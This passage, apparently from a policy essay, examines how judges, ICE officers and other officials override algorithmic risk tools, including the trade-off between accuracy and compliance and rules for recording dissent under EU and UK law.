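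Overrides based on factors the tool has already counted are much less likely to improve on it. Cohen and colleagues found that more than half of the reasons federal officers gave for discretionary overrides concerned things the PCRA already measures. The adjusted risk levels predicted arrests less well than the original levels, so the officers as a group don't seem to have been correcting the tool's weights.

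Some overrides reflect the officer's workload rather than the person's risk. Federal officers sometimes raised a person's risk level because he wore a location monitor or owed fines, which made him more work to supervise. That may be a good reason to give the officer a smaller caseload, but it shouldn't change the person's risk level.

Fear and recent events are worse reasons to override the tool. The weaker bail judges detained more low-risk people after hearing the case of another defendant who had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release. Misconduct among the people they released did not detectably change. Koulish and Calvo imagined a similar effect on an ICE officer who reads a frightening file just before a harmless one, and the bail researchers could measure it. The judges may have been overestimating the danger or protecting themselves from blame. Judges who did worse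 than the tool were also much more likely to have worked in law enforcement, though that doesn't show that the earlier job caused their mistakes.

Upward overrides have a worse record than downward ones, but the direction of an override matters less than this suggests, because many upward overrides came from blanket policies and the main measure in the bail study combines a judge's overrides in both directions. The stronger reason to distrust upward overrides is that an official who wrongly detains someone never finds out, while a judge who releases the wrong person will probably hear about it.

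### What an agency must know before it edits

Before an agency changes its scoring in response to overrides, it needs to know how people with the same score behaved with and without an override. A probation office can start with its own files. A detention agency also needs some randomness, such as randomly assigned cases or an experiment, and enough releases to learn from. ICE doesn't appear to have checked outcomes before it rewrote its scoring in 2014.

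It also has to know whose judgement it would be copying. In the bail study, good and bad judges overrode the tool about equally often, at similar scores and for similar-looking defendants. If nine judges in ten do worse than the tool and all have similar caseloads, then roughly nine overrides in ten come from judges whose overrides do harm on average, and a count of overrides would mostly reflect their views. It is also hard to identify the good judges. With about 600 cases per judge, Angelova and colleagues could estimate how many judges did better than the tool but generally couldn't say reliably which ones.

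Whether adding points to the tool could help depends on why people override it. Allegheny County needed to repair its database queries, and adding points for families whose scores looked too low would have left the fault in place. If good judges are releasing people who have started treatment, the agency could record treatment as a new factor and test whether it improves predictions. The tool already counts drug use, so raising the points for it because officers keep mentioning it would need the same test.

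Finally, the agency has to separate a person's risk from the effect of its own actions. If closer supervision works as well as Assamidanov and Powell believe, the people whom officers moved to a higher risk level will have few new arrests. An agency that treats this as evidence of low risk may lower their scores and withdraw the supervision that was preventing those arrests.

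## The trade-off between accuracy and compliance

A tool that predicts better than its users can still lead to worse decisions if they often reject its advice. An agency that wants good outcomes therefore has to count the mistakes in final decisions:

L = c × (loss on followed cases) + (1 − c) × (loss on overridden cases)

L is the average loss per case, where loss means the harm from mistakes, and c is compliance. Because c depends on what the tool recommends, the agency can't simply pick the tool with the best recommendations. A more accurate tool may recommend release for people whom officers refuse to release, and officers then decide more of the cases by their own judgement.

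Lower compliance can lead to better decisions. Hotline workers in Allegheny County seem to have helped some families by departing from faulty scores. De-Arteaga and colleagues also point out that following a tool differs from trusting it when the tool measures only part of what matters. For example, a worker may believe a low score and still send an investigator because of what the caller said.

### Three tools for the same people

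Suppose an agency has to choose one of three tools to assess the same 1,000 people. Assume that officers never override a recommendation to detain, which was nearly true of ICE's staff before 2017, and that they override release recommendations more often when the tool makes more of them. All the numbers in this example are invented.

| | Tool A | Tool B | Tool C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release recommendations | 600 | 350 | 100 |
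| Share of these that officers override | 50% | 10% | 2% |
| People released | 300 | 315 | 98 |
| Compliance across all 1,000 recommendations | 70% | 96.5% | 99.8% |

Tool B recommends release for 250 fewer people than tool A, but 15 more people are actually released. An agency using A could therefore release more people by deferring to its officers and switching to B. Moving from B to C would raise compliance by another 3.3 points, but 217 fewer people would be released. An administrator who judged the tools by compliance alone would choose C.

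Suppose the 350 people B would release are all among A's 600. B's advantage then assumes that officers would release some people under B whom they would detain under A, on the same facts and with the same recommendation. Under A, officers release only 300 people in total, so they must detain at least 50 of these 350. Under B they detain 35, so at least 15 people are released whom the same officers would have detained under A.

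Removing the release recommendations that officers find absurd can increase releases only if officers then take the remaining ones more seriously. If they judged each person the same way under either tool, removing release recommendations could only reduce the number of releases. The case for this concession therefore depends largely on officers trusting the tool more after the change.

### Counting mistakes as well as releases

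The number of people released doesn't measure accuracy, because the agency might be releasing the wrong ones. Suppose we know how all 1,000 people would behave if released. A real agency wouldn't know this, because of selective labels. Of the 100 people with the lowest scores, 5 would do harm, as would 25 of the next 250, 50 of the 250 after that, and 200 of the remaining 400. C recommends release only for the lowest 100, B for the lowest 350, and A for the lowest 600.

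Suppose also that a harmful release is three times as bad as a needless detention, and that officers choose at random which release recommendations to override. By the rule given earlier, officers should detain people whose chance of harm is above 25%. A's recommendations are the best by this standard, since it recommends release for the groups with a 5%, 10% and 20% chance of harm and detention for the group with a 50% chance. The losses below count each needless detention as 1 and each harmful release as 3.

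| | Tool A | Tool B | Tool C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost if officers always complied | 440 | 490 | 640 |
| Harmless people detained in practice | 460 | 432 | 627 |
| Harmful people released in practice | 40 | 27 | 5 |
| Cost in practice | 580 | 513 | 642 |

A would be the best tool if officers always followed it, but B leads to the best decisions. A's average loss is 0.70 × 0.46 + 0.30 × 0.87, or about 0.58, while B's is 0.965 × 0.50 + 0.035 × 0.91, or about 0.51. Followed cases turn out slightly worse under B, but officers override only 3.5% of cases, compared with 30% under A, and overridden cases turn out badly under both tools.

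A becomes the better tool if the officers using it are good at choosing whom to hold. Suppose the 300 people they detain against its advice include 70 of the 80 who would do harm. A's cost then falls to 460, below B's 513. With the same knowledge, officers using B could do better still, but only if they kept looking for dangerous cases after getting used to agreeing with the tool.

The choice also depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. If a harmful release were nine times as bad as a needless detention, C would do slightly better than B, with a weighted error total of 672 against 675. An agency might sincerely hold that view and choose C because of the harm those releases do, but the 99.8% compliance would not be the reason.

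### What a penalty on overrides does to the score

An agency could write its wish for compliance directly into the procedure that sets the tool's points. It would then choose the points that minimise

prediction error + λ × override rate

The Greek letter λ (lambda) sets how much prediction error the agency will accept to avoid overrides. At zero, only prediction matters.

Suppose 10% of people with an old drug conviction do harm when released, but officers treat them as if the figure were 40%. Let the prediction error be the squared distance between the tool's score and 10%, and let the override rate rise with the squared distance between the score and 40%. If both distances count equally when λ is 1, the best score is

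Score = (10% + λ × 40%) / (1 + λ)

| λ | Score |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10% |
| 1 | 25% |
| 4 | 34% |
| 9 | 37% |

If the tool recommends detention above 25%, its recommendation changes from release to detention once λ passes 1, even though nobody has become more dangerous. When λ is 9, the score hardly depends on behaviour. A treatment programme that halved the real rate of harm would lower the score by only half a percentage point, to 36.5%, but a frightening news story that raised the officers' estimate from 40% to 60% would raise it to 55%. The tool is then mostly predicting what officers think, so an officer who consults it for a second opinion gets an opinion much like her own.

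As far as its released files show, ICE did not use such a formula, but its manual edit in January 2014 had a similar aim.

L and the penalty account for compliance differently. L counts an override only through the decision it leads to, so an override that corrects a mistake lowers the loss. The penalty counts that same override against the tool, just as it would a careless one.

### Letting people adjust the forecast

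An agency may be able to raise compliance without changing its predictions, by giving users some control over them. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016) tested this in the three laboratory studies in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*. Participants earned money for accurate forecasts and chose between their own forecasts and those of an algorithm that experts had built. They were considerably more likely to choose the imperfect algorithm if they could modify its forecasts, even slightly, and they forecast better as a result.

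The effect makes sense if people object to losing control more than to the forecast itself. *An Anatomy of Algorithm Aversion* (Sunstein and Gaffe, 2024) also lists a desire for agency among the causes of people's resistance to algorithms. But in six experiments in *Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019), lay people gave more weight to advice when they thought it came from an algorithm. Experts seem more attached to their own judgement, according to a summary of that work in *The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice* (Grand-Clément and Pauphilet, 2022). Officers and judges probably have more in common with the experts.

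Federal probation already has something like an adjustable forecast, but Cohen and colleagues found that officers' discretionary changes made its predictions worse. This doesn't contradict the laboratory result, because the comparisons differ. The forecasters did better than people who couldn't adjust the algorithm and who ignored it more often, while the officers did worse than the tool would have done alone. Both could be true of the same tool, so letting people adjust it may be worthwhile if they would otherwise ignore it, but not if they would mostly have followed it.

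The forecasters also earned more when they were right, an incentive that most officers lack. An ICE supervisor who could change a risk score by a few points might always raise it by the full amount, since she would face no penalty for a needless detention.

### Updates that break users' trust

People learn from experience which cases a tool handles reliably, so even an update that makes it more accurate can disrupt their work. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a doctor whose tool predicts with 95% accuracy which patients will return to hospital. She has learned that it is reliable for elderly patients. The developer then replaces it with a tool that is 98% accurate but makes its mistakes on elderly patients, and she keeps trusting its predictions for them when she should now be careful.

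To test this, the researchers hired people online to sort objects as defective or not with help from an AI adviser called Marvin. Workers who accepted Marvin's answer gained 4 cents if it was right and lost 16 cents if it was wrong. They could instead have the correct answer computed, which earned nothing. Marvin was right 80% of the time. Its mistakes followed a pattern, such as always getting blue squares wrong, so workers who spotted the pattern could make money.

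Halfway through the 150 rounds, Marvin's accuracy rose to 85%. For some workers, Marvin now made mistakes only on some of the objects it used to get wrong, such as small blue squares, and these workers earned more. For others, Marvin began to make mistakes on objects it used to get right. These workers earned less than they would have with the old, less accurate Marvin, because they had to learn a new pattern.

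Real updates can be incompatible in the same way. When Bansal and colleagues trained a simple model to predict reoffending on 200 cases and then retrained it on 5,000, its AUC rose from 0.68 to 0.72, but the new model misclassified 28% of the cases the old one had got right. They then penalized such new mistakes during training. A small penalty made the updates more compatible with little loss of accuracy, but a larger one made the predictions noticeably worse.

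The researchers also tried penalising the new model for departing from the old model's predictions. One version applied the penalty even where the old model had been wrong, which pushed the new model to copy its mistakes. Penalising only new mistakes worked best on all three of their data sets. An agency that penalises a tool for every override would, in much the same way, push it to copy officers' mistakes.

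The Marvin experiment probably understates how long people in detention agencies would take to adjust, because Marvin's users found out after every round whether they had been right, and officers who detain people don't. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet describe a theoretical study by de Véricourt and Gurkan of decision makers who see results only when they act. In that setting, even a perfectly rational decision maker may never learn how good the machine is and may keep overruling it indefinitely.

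A developer could instead tailor each update to what the individual user has come to expect. Martinez, Gal and colleagues (2020), in *Personalization in Human-AI Teams*, found that this improved the trade-off between compatibility and accuracy by about 20% on average, and by up to 300% for certain users. But personalization would be hard to defend in a court, because two defendants with identical records would get different scores if they came before different judges, and consistency was one of the main reasons for using a tool.

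### Advice for people who follow only some of it

If users will check or reject some of a tool's advice, a designer could train the tool to improve the decisions they reach together. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2020) simulated this in *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?* with a user who accepts the tool's answer when its confidence is high enough and otherwise works out the case herself. The team gained a point for a correct decision, lost a point for a mistake, and lost half a point whenever the user worked out a case herself. In the main tests, the researchers assumed that she was always right when she did so.

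On one artificial data set, a less accurate tool helped the team make better decisions. On real reoffending data, training a simple model for the team's performance cut the model's accuracy from 67% to 50% and raised the team's expected score only from 0.485 to 0.500. A person who ignored the tool and worked out every case would also score 0.5. The retrained model seems to have raised the score because it was almost never confident enough for anyone to accept its advice. When the researchers scored the team on whether its decisions were right, it did slightly worse than before. The assumption that the person is always right also fits judges poorly, because they can't work out who will reoffend just by spending more time on the file.

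Grand-Clément and Pauphilet study a series of linked decisions, in which users follow the tool only some of the time and otherwise do what they have always done:

Actual practice = θ × recommended practice + (1 − θ) × usual practice

θ (theta) is the chance that the user follows any given recommendation. A plan that would be ideal if everyone followed it can provably lead to much worse results than having no tool at all, because users may start the plan and not finish it.

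An invented bail case shows how. The tool recommends releasing a defendant and, if he misses an appointment, sending him a reminder. Usual practice is to detain him at the start, and to jail anyone who has been released and then misses an appointment. Score the usual outcome as 0. Suppose release followed by a reminder is worth +1, while release followed by jail is worth −5, because he has found work in the meantime and now loses it. If he is certain to miss an appointment, the expected value of the tool's plan is

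θ² × 1 − θ × (1 − θ) × 5

If a judge follows each recommendation 90% of the time, the plan has a value of +0.36. At 70% the value is −0.56, and she would have done better without the tool. The plan improves on having no tool only if θ, the probability that she follows a recommendation, is above about 83%. Below that, the tool should recommend what the judge already does, even though release with a reminder is the better policy.

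Grand-Clément and Pauphilet limit this support for concessions. If each case is independent and involves a single decision, and users follow all recommendations at the same rate, the best recommendation is the best action. Partial compliance then makes results worse without changing the advice the tool should give. Many bail and detention decisions come close to meeting these conditions, at least at the first hearing. An agency that wants to justify moving from A to B therefore has to show that compliance depends on what the tool recommends. The researchers think this is plausible, since people may be more willing to accept advice that is close to their usual practice, and they extend their model to allow for it.

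### When a recommendation changes what the judge wants

Compliance can also be too high. McLaughlin and Spiess (2022), in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, model a judge who has information the tool lacks but faces a personal penalty if she goes against its advice and turns out to be wrong. The penalty might be an audit or public criticism, and it will often be greater for releasing someone than for detaining someone.

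As before, let a needless detention cost 1 and a harmful release cost 3, so that the judge should detain anyone whose chance of harm is above 25%. Suppose a harmful release costs her another 6 if the tool had recommended detention. Her threshold after a detention recommendation is now

1 / (1 + 3 + 6) = 10%

A judge takes the tool's advice into account and estimates that a man has a 15% chance of harm. She detains him, even though she would release him if she counted only the harm to him and the public. Compliance goes up and decisions get worse, because the judge stops acting on what she knows. McLaughlin and Spiess show that a recommendation can even be worse than none.

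The proposed remedy is to reduce how often the tool makes the recommendation that distorts decisions. If judges are afraid to release people against advice, the tool should recommend release instead of detention in some borderline cases. A penalty on overrides would usually have the opposite effect. ICE's staff almost never overrode detention recommendations, so an administrator trying to reduce overrides would recommend detention more often. But under this model, the administrator should recommend it less often if staff complied because they feared blame. The override rate alone isn't enough to tell whether that was the reason.

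A tool can also be designed to give no recommendation when its prediction is uncertain. McLaughlin and Spiess prove that, if the lack of a recommendation puts no pressure on the judge, a well-designed tool with this option leads to decisions at least as good as those of the judge alone or the tool alone, whichever is better. This result partly supports ICE's use of "supervisor to determine" cells, although ICE is not known to have placed them where its predictions were weakest.

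### Evidence from tools in use

Most of these results come from lab experiments, simulations or theory. Albright's study of Kentucky bail and Hausman's 2025 study of ICE are better evidence that recommendations affect real decisions, but neither compared a more accurate tool with one whose accuracy was reduced to increase compliance. The closest field evidence comes from studies of commerce that Grand-Clément and Pauphilet review.

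Warehouse workers at the Chinese retailer Alibaba often rejected the box size that an algorithm recommended. The algorithm did not account for goods that fold or compress, so workers could sometimes use a smaller box. Sun and colleagues (2022) changed the recommendation when workers had more than a 50% chance of rejecting it. Rejections fell by 19.3%, and packing time fell by 4.5%. The fall in packing time is the important result, because the company could have reduced rejections just by recommending the boxes workers would have picked.

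Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020) ran a field experiment at a car parts retailer, where merchants overrode the tool's recommendations 71% of the time and reduced profitability by nearly 6%. If the retailer had changed the tool to match its merchants' decisions, it would still have lost most of that profit. But overrides raised profits on newer products, for which the tool had little sales history. Matching the merchants' decisions only on newer products could have raised profits, and the retailer could identify those products from its profit data.

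A detention agency could copy Alibaba's method but would have trouble checking the result. Alibaba can check by timing every order. If ICE changed its recommendations in cases where supervisors were likely to refuse release, it could tell whether overrides had fallen, but not whether its decisions had improved.

### The case for concessions

Where the law gives an officer or judge the final decision, an agency can't impose the best recommendations and has to choose among the ones people will follow. An accurate tool that nobody uses is no better than no tool, and Pennsylvania's sentencing advice went almost unused. If officers find half of a tool's release recommendations ridiculous, they may also ignore the sensible half. If they do, a tool that makes only the sensible recommendations will get more people released.

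Officers may also be right when they override the tool. The Alibaba workers knew that items could be folded, and a detention officer may know that a local shelter has closed. If the agency can't add such facts to the tool quickly, moving its recommendations closer to what officers do may be the next best way to use what they know.

A concession can also be a first step. Bastani and colleagues, whose work Grand-Clément and Pauphilet cite, designed short tips that ask people to change their current practice only slightly, and tested them in a controlled experiment. Similarly, an agency could start with B and add release recommendations as officers saw that most of the people they released came to court. The agency would have to tell officers how those cases turned out.

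### The case against them

The gain in credibility is the weakest part of the argument for B. In the Marvin experiment, workers lost trust when mistakes appeared in new places, so it is plausible that people would regain some trust if a tool stopped giving advice they disliked. But the workers could see which advice was wrong, whereas an officer may dislike advice that is right. None of the studies of courts or ICE shows officers releasing more people because a tool had begun to recommend release less often.

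A recommendation can also do some good even when officials usually reject it. Virginia's judges rejected more than half of the diversion recommendations they received. An administrator focused on compliance would have dropped these recommendations, even though they kept some people out of jail or prison.

Concessions may also encourage more overrides. If officers know that enough objections will change the tool, they have a reason to object whenever they want stricter rules, whatever they think about the individual case. After the agency moves from A to B, officers still reject 10% of release recommendations, so the same reasoning about compliance would lead the agency to move to C. It would stop at B if it measured L, but it has no reason to stop there if it measures only compliance.

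The people affected by a tool have no say in the concessions an agency makes to get staff to follow it. At ICE, staff mostly objected to release, so concessions to them would mostly mean more detention. Green argues that requiring human oversight can create a false sense of security about a flawed algorithm. Adjusting a tool to its users also creates a false sense of security about the users' own decisions. A supervisor who detains someone can point to a risk score that seems to support her independently, even though the agency raised the score because supervisors kept detaining similar people.

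Finally, an agency can try to raise compliance without changing the tool. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet describe a study by Caro and de Tejada Cuenca of store managers who departed from price recommendations, apparently because they could see stock and sales more easily than revenue. The researchers then made revenue more visible. A detention agency could show officers how many of the people they released came to court.

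If an agency still decides to make a concession, it can move the cutoff for recommending release without falsifying its predictions. A, B and C can all use the same scores and differ only in that cutoff. Under B, an officer could still see that a person whom the tool recommends detaining has only a 20% chance of doing harm. If the agency instead changes the points that make up the score, as ICE did for drug possession in 2014, the officer sees only a higher risk score and can't tell that it includes a concession.

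## Rules for recording dissent and acting on it

An agency can learn from objections only if they reach it. In October 2024, the UK Home Office gave border officers Helios, a new system for searching watchlists. An officer who spots a false entry in Helios has the same problem as a judge who spots one in the data behind a risk score, although Helios doesn't score anyone and so isn't a risk tool. Before Helios, a dedicated team corrected such mistakes in real time. After the change, only the owners of the original records could correct them, and officers had no proper way to report mistakes to those owners.

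*Home Office reprimanded after personal information failings at UK border*, a statement by the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, reports that over the following ten days staff sent 87 correction requests to the old team, which could no longer act on them. Staff also had instructions to leave personal information out of their reports, which made it virtually impossible to correct anyone's record. In October 2025 the Home Office introduced a temporary online form that let officers identify cases by reference number, according to Biometric Update's *ICO reprimands UK Home Office over border watchlist errors*. By March 2026 staff had reported more than 6,500 problems, and the Home Office had removed around 5,000 incorrect records.

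The small number of complaints in the summer of 2025 made the data look much better than it was. A low override rate can mislead in the same way if disagreeing with a tool is difficult or takes too long.

### Who has to explain a decision

The Home Office also uses a tool called Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC), which applies "business rules" to immigration records and recommends what staff should consider doing next. The Home Office told the ICO that IPIC saves staff from searching for the next suitable record or action. Training materials mention recommendations about deportations, immigration bail conditions, and the scheme that lets EU citizens stay in the UK after Brexit.

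The campaign group Privacy International obtained these materials after a year of freedom of information requests. According to its article *Automating the hostile environment*, officials have to explain why they reject a recommendation, but not why they accept one. They also have longer to change a rejection than an acceptance.

Suppose an official gets 40 recommendations a day and doubts 8 of them, and each explanation takes ten minutes. Explaining all 8 would take 80 minutes. If she is behind on her work, she may explain only the 3 doubts she feels surest about and accept the other 5 recommendations. Her logged rejection rate would then be 7.5%, although she doubted 20% of the recommendations.

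Agencies can choose other rules about reasons, and each makes some decision easier than another:

| Who must explain | Decision that saves work | What the log leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone who rejects a recommendation (IPIC) | Accepting it | Weak doubts, and reasons for accepting |
| Anyone who detains | Release | Reasons for release |
| Everyone | Neither | Little, though many reasons may be boilerplate |
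| A random sample, chosen after the decision | Neither | Reasons in the other cases |

Requiring officials to explain decisions to detain isn't neutral either, but it suits a law that treats liberty as the default. The New York police made fewer stops once officers had to document them more fully, which suggests that such a rule could reduce detention. Having officials explain only a random sample of decisions would take much less time than having them explain every one. But they would have to reconstruct their reasons afterwards, and some would presumably invent better ones.

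The time limit for undoing an acceptance may be shorter because accepting a recommendation could start a process that is hard to stop. But an official who accepts a recommendation and later finds a medical report in the file should be able to correct the decision. If the system no longer lets her, it should at least let her record that she has changed her mind.

Carelessly accepting an IPIC recommendation does limited harm if acceptance only means opening a file and deciding the case afresh, but it decides the case if the official then simply carries out the recommended action. The Home Office refers to the next action "to be considered", which fits the first reading, while Privacy International fears that officials under pressure will rubber-stamp the advice.

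### Overrides in one direction

Spain's police use a tool called VioGén to estimate the risk that a woman who has reported her partner or former partner will suffer more violence. Officers may raise its risk rating but not lower it. The Eticas Foundation reported in a 2022 audit that officers kept the tool's rating in about 95% of cases.

The reason for this rule is sensible, since underestimating the danger can lead to a woman's death, while overestimating it mostly uses up police time. That time is limited, though, so a patrol sent to one house is unavailable to others. The same rule would be much harder to defend for a detention tool, because each upward override can lead to someone being locked up.

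A rule that allows only upward overrides also keeps an agency from learning when officers think the tool's level is too high. Suppose officers think the level is too low for 50 women in 1,000 and too high for another 50. They raise the level for the first 50 but have to accept it for the others. The log shows 95% agreement, and every objection in it is that the tool underestimates risk. If administrators adjusted the points to match the log, they could only raise them. Spain could avoid this by allowing dissent without an override, so that officers could record that a level seems too high while keeping the protection it triggers in place.

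In 2025 Spain's Interior Ministry revised VioGén and dropped its lowest risk level, "no appreciable risk", so every open case now counts as at least low risk. The ministry could see without officers' objections that telling a woman her risk was not appreciable was a problem. Because officers had been able to override that rating, override rates from before and after the change aren't comparable.

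Catalonia's prisons use RisCanvi to estimate, among other things, whether a prisoner will reoffend, and staff can correct its result. AlgorithmWatch, a research and advocacy organisation, reported in 2021 that staff disagreed with the tool only 3.2% of the time. RisCanvi and VioGén have different users and different rules about what counts as a disagreement, and neither system's percentage is broken down by risk level, so the percentages don't show whether RisCanvi is better or its users are more gullible.

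### Who reviews an override

Many agencies require a supervisor to approve overrides, or at least require officers to justify them in writing. Green lists both as measures that agencies already use and that researchers still need to evaluate. These requirements could prevent careless overrides but also good ones, because an officer may not want to argue with her boss over a borderline case.

Supervisors' approval decisions can also change the balance between upward and downward overrides. Suppose officers ask to raise the risk level for 100 people and lower it for 100 others, and supervisors approve 80 of the first requests and 40 of the second. Two-thirds of the resulting overrides are upward, even though the requests were evenly split. A log of only the final decisions would make the officers look harsher than they are. The agency should therefore keep the refused requests too. ICE could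 do this because its officers and supervisors recorded their views separately.

Reviewing only rejected recommendations also misses those that officers wrongly accept. If an officer accepts a recommendation to detain that was based on someone else's conviction, no supervisor will look at the case unless the agency also reviews some acceptances.

An agency could instead give the decision to someone outside it. *Risk Assessment Tools* (Chugh, 2022) proposes that immigration judges, not ICE officials, should have the main responsibility for assessing whether a detainee can be released, using a reformed tool. That would remove ICE's supervisors from the first decision, but it wouldn't guarantee good overrides. Most of the bail judges Angelova, Dobbie and Yang studied did worse than their tool, and immigration judges belong to the executive branch, so they are less independent than ordinary federal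 judges.

### What to write down

A useful record would let someone reconstruct the decision without interviewing the officer. It needs to include the tool's version, the facts entered, the score, the recommendation, and what the officer wanted instead.

The officer should also record the type of objection. A short list would cover most cases: a wrong fact, a risk level that seems too high or low, an unsuitable action, or an instruction from the office. Officers may choose whichever reason causes them the least trouble, so someone should check the recorded reasons against a few case files.

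The record would be more informative still if officers entered a preliminary decision before seeing the tool's advice. Green cites experiments in which this improved the decisions that people and algorithms reached together. It would also show how often the advice changed an officer's mind, which a compliance rate can't show. If officers choose detention for 700 of 1,000 people beforehand and for 690 afterwards, the tool probably has little effect on the total, however often officers agree with it, though individual decisions may have changed in both directions. But an officer who has already entered a decision may be more reluctant to change it.

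### Who can see the rules

Outsiders can't object to a change in a tool's scoring that nobody has disclosed. The Home Office withheld parts of IPIC's business rules under an exemption for information that could harm the operation of immigration controls, and the ICO's decision *Home Office* (2024) upheld the refusal. The Home Office also refused to give Privacy International a list of the decisions on which the tool gives advice, saying that migrants would submit false information to get better results.

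The Home Office's worry about cheating is reasonable for facts that people can fake. If a tool gave credit for living with relatives, people might claim relatives they didn't have. But nobody can change the date of an old conviction by learning how many points it carries. Privacy International argues that merely knowing which kinds of decision the tool covers wouldn't help anyone cheat, which seems right. An agency could also publish the date, purpose and expected effect of each edit while keeping a few easily faked factors secret.

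Secrecy matters more because migrants can't correct data they don't know the tool is using. IPIC uses data on health, vulnerability, detention and electronic monitoring, and Privacy International points to thousands of cases in which Home Office records had the wrong name, photograph or immigration status. Outsiders had to find out about an earlier algorithm for sorting visa applications before they could threaten to sue over its treatment of certain nationalities. Under that threat, the Home Office agreed in 2020 to withdraw it.

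### The EU's duties

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires the makers of "high-risk" AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output correctly, stay aware of automation bias, and disregard, override or reverse the output. Under Article 26, the organisation using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

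The Act's list of high-risk uses includes systems that help law enforcement assess someone's risk of offending or of becoming a victim of crime, and systems that help immigration authorities assess the risk a person poses, including the risk of irregular migration. The EU has postponed the duties for these uses from August 2026 to December 2027. As passed in 2024, the Act gave public authorities until August 2030 to make systems already in use comply. A separate ban on predicting that someone will commit a crime solely from profiling or personality traits has applied since February 2025, but it doesn't cover tools that support a human assessment based on facts linked to criminal activity.

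VioGén and RisCanvi are used for purposes on the list, but the duties apply only to AI systems. The Act's preamble excludes systems that only carry out rules written entirely by people. The RCA would probably have been exempt for that reason if ICE had been a European agency, because officials chose its points by hand. This is odd, because hand-set points need oversight at least as much as a model tested against outcomes.

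Article 14 requires that officers be able to override the tool, but lets the agency decide what form they fill in, who reviews it, and whether to learn from it. Spain's rule that officers can only raise a rating could conflict with the power to disregard the output "in any particular situation", unless officers can set aside a high rating in some other way. High-risk systems must keep automatic logs, but these need not contain an officer's reasons. The Act creates a public database of high-risk systems, but puts the entries for law enforcement and migration in a section the public can't see.

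### The UK's rules

In Britain, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 treats a decision as solely automated if no person was meaningfully involved in it. For most personal data, an organisation may now make significant decisions this way if it tells people about them and lets them comment, contest the result and get a person to intervene. The limits are stricter for sensitive data such as health records. Much of the Act's data protection part took effect on 5 February 2026, according to techUK's *ICO publishes update to government on economic growth commitments*.

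If the human involvement is meaningful, those safeguards don't apply. Agencies therefore have a legal reason to say that their officials really decide, and critics have a reason to disprove it. In August 2025 Privacy International filed a complaint with the ICO about IPIC and a second tool, which recommends whether people on immigration bail should keep wearing a GPS ankle tag. Computer Weekly's *ICO investigates lawfulness of algorithms used in immigration enforcement* reports that the second tool uses an automated "harm score" to set the minimum time a person must wear the tag. The Home Office used it for more than 1,700 quarterly reviews in 80 days in 2023. The complaint alleges that "design nudges" lead caseworkers to accept both tools' advice with little scrutiny.

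Override rates could become evidence in such disputes. Green notes that earlier guidance from the ICO and a European data protection body warned that decisions might count as solely automated if people agreed with the algorithm too often. A high rate of agreement is a sensible reason to investigate, but a required override rate would be a bad target. An agency could meet it by encouraging staff to make trivial changes, just as an agency with a ceiling on overrides could stay under it by removing the recommendations staff dislike.

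The ICO is preparing a statutory code on AI and automated decisions. It had not yet developed the code when it wrote to ministers in 2026, according to Biometric Update's *UK ICO plans guidance to build public confidence in AI, biometrics deployments*. The code could usefully specify what evidence shows that human involvement is meaningful, because an official's signature doesn't.

### Green's case against relying on oversight

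Green doubts that any of these laws can do what legislators expect. Of the 41 policies he surveyed, 20 restrict solely automated decisions, 14 emphasize human discretion, and 7 require "meaningful" human input. He argues that agencies can satisfy the restrictions on automated decisions by having a person rubber-stamp them, that discretion often makes decisions worse, and that nobody has defined meaningful input in a way that reliably improves decisions.

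He finds problems with the usual ingredients of meaningful oversight. Court officials can already override algorithms, but mostly do so badly. Explanations of how an algorithm works can lead people to trust it even when it is wrong. Telling people to consider all the evidence doesn't free them from automation bias, which persists even after training and explicit instructions to check the machine. This is a problem for Article 14, which relies partly on overseers being aware of the bias.

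Green also argues that oversight rules do harm by making a bad tool look safe enough to adopt. In *State v. Loomis*, Wisconsin's supreme court had doubts about COMPAS, a commercial tool that predicts new arrests, but let judges use it in sentencing as long as they exercised discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence partly because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green replies that a score has no purpose if it never changes a sentence, and that if it does, the judge's freedom to ignore it isn't enough to justify its use.

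Oversight can also shift blame onto the people who use a tool. After Detroit police wrongly arrested a man because of a false facial recognition match, the police chief and the companies behind the system blamed the investigators, even though the chief had said that the system was wrong 96% of the time. The investigators could have been more careful, but they hadn't chosen to buy the system.

The best reply is that people sometimes catch a tool's mistakes. Green acknowledges that the hotline workers in Allegheny County did, and they had access to the original records and experience of screening calls without a score. Many of the failures he cites come from settings where people had neither. He accepts that better design might help and calls how much it can help an open empirical question. But he expects the gains to be tightly limited, because checking a prediction can be harder than making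 one, and agencies usually adopt algorithms because they predict better than the staff who are supposed to check them.

A defender of oversight could also say that people do more than improve predictions, since a judge may show mercy. On this view, the tool estimates the risk and the judge decides how much it should count. Green replies that the two jobs don't stay separate. Judges, law students and lay people in experiments with simulated cases gave risk more weight relative to other considerations when they saw a risk score. That is a serious objection, though simulated cases may exaggerate the effect. In real courts, Virginia's judges continued to be lenient with young people who had high scores.

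Overrides are also useful as a record of what officials did, even when they correct the tool poorly. For example, the pattern of decisions in ICE's New York office helped persuade a federal judge that the agency had an unwritten policy.

Green wants to keep people involved in decisions. He would require an agency to justify in writing why it needs an algorithm, with evidence that the planned human oversight works, and to win public approval before using it. This puts responsibility on the people who choose the tool. Major edits need the same scrutiny as the original tool, because an agency can change a tool after adopting it. ICE introduced the RCA as a reform, then removed its release recommendations in 2017.

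### A procedure for editing a tool

The following procedure is for an agency that wants to learn from overrides without simply copying them. No agency or court discussed here has tested it as a whole.

1. Keep separate logs of upward and downward overrides, and divide each by the number of recommendations that staff could have overridden in that direction. Include refused requests. This needs no experiment to justify it, since a combined rate can hide the fact that staff reject most advice to release.

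2. Decide in advance what will trigger a review, such as staff in several offices rejecting more than 30% of one kind of recommendation. The trigger should start an inquiry and never change the points by itself. The 30% is arbitrary, and an agency would have to find a workable figure by trial.

3. Sort the objections by cause. Only a claim that the tool misjudges risk should lead to a change in points, and whoever has authority over policy should decide openly on objections to the recommended action.

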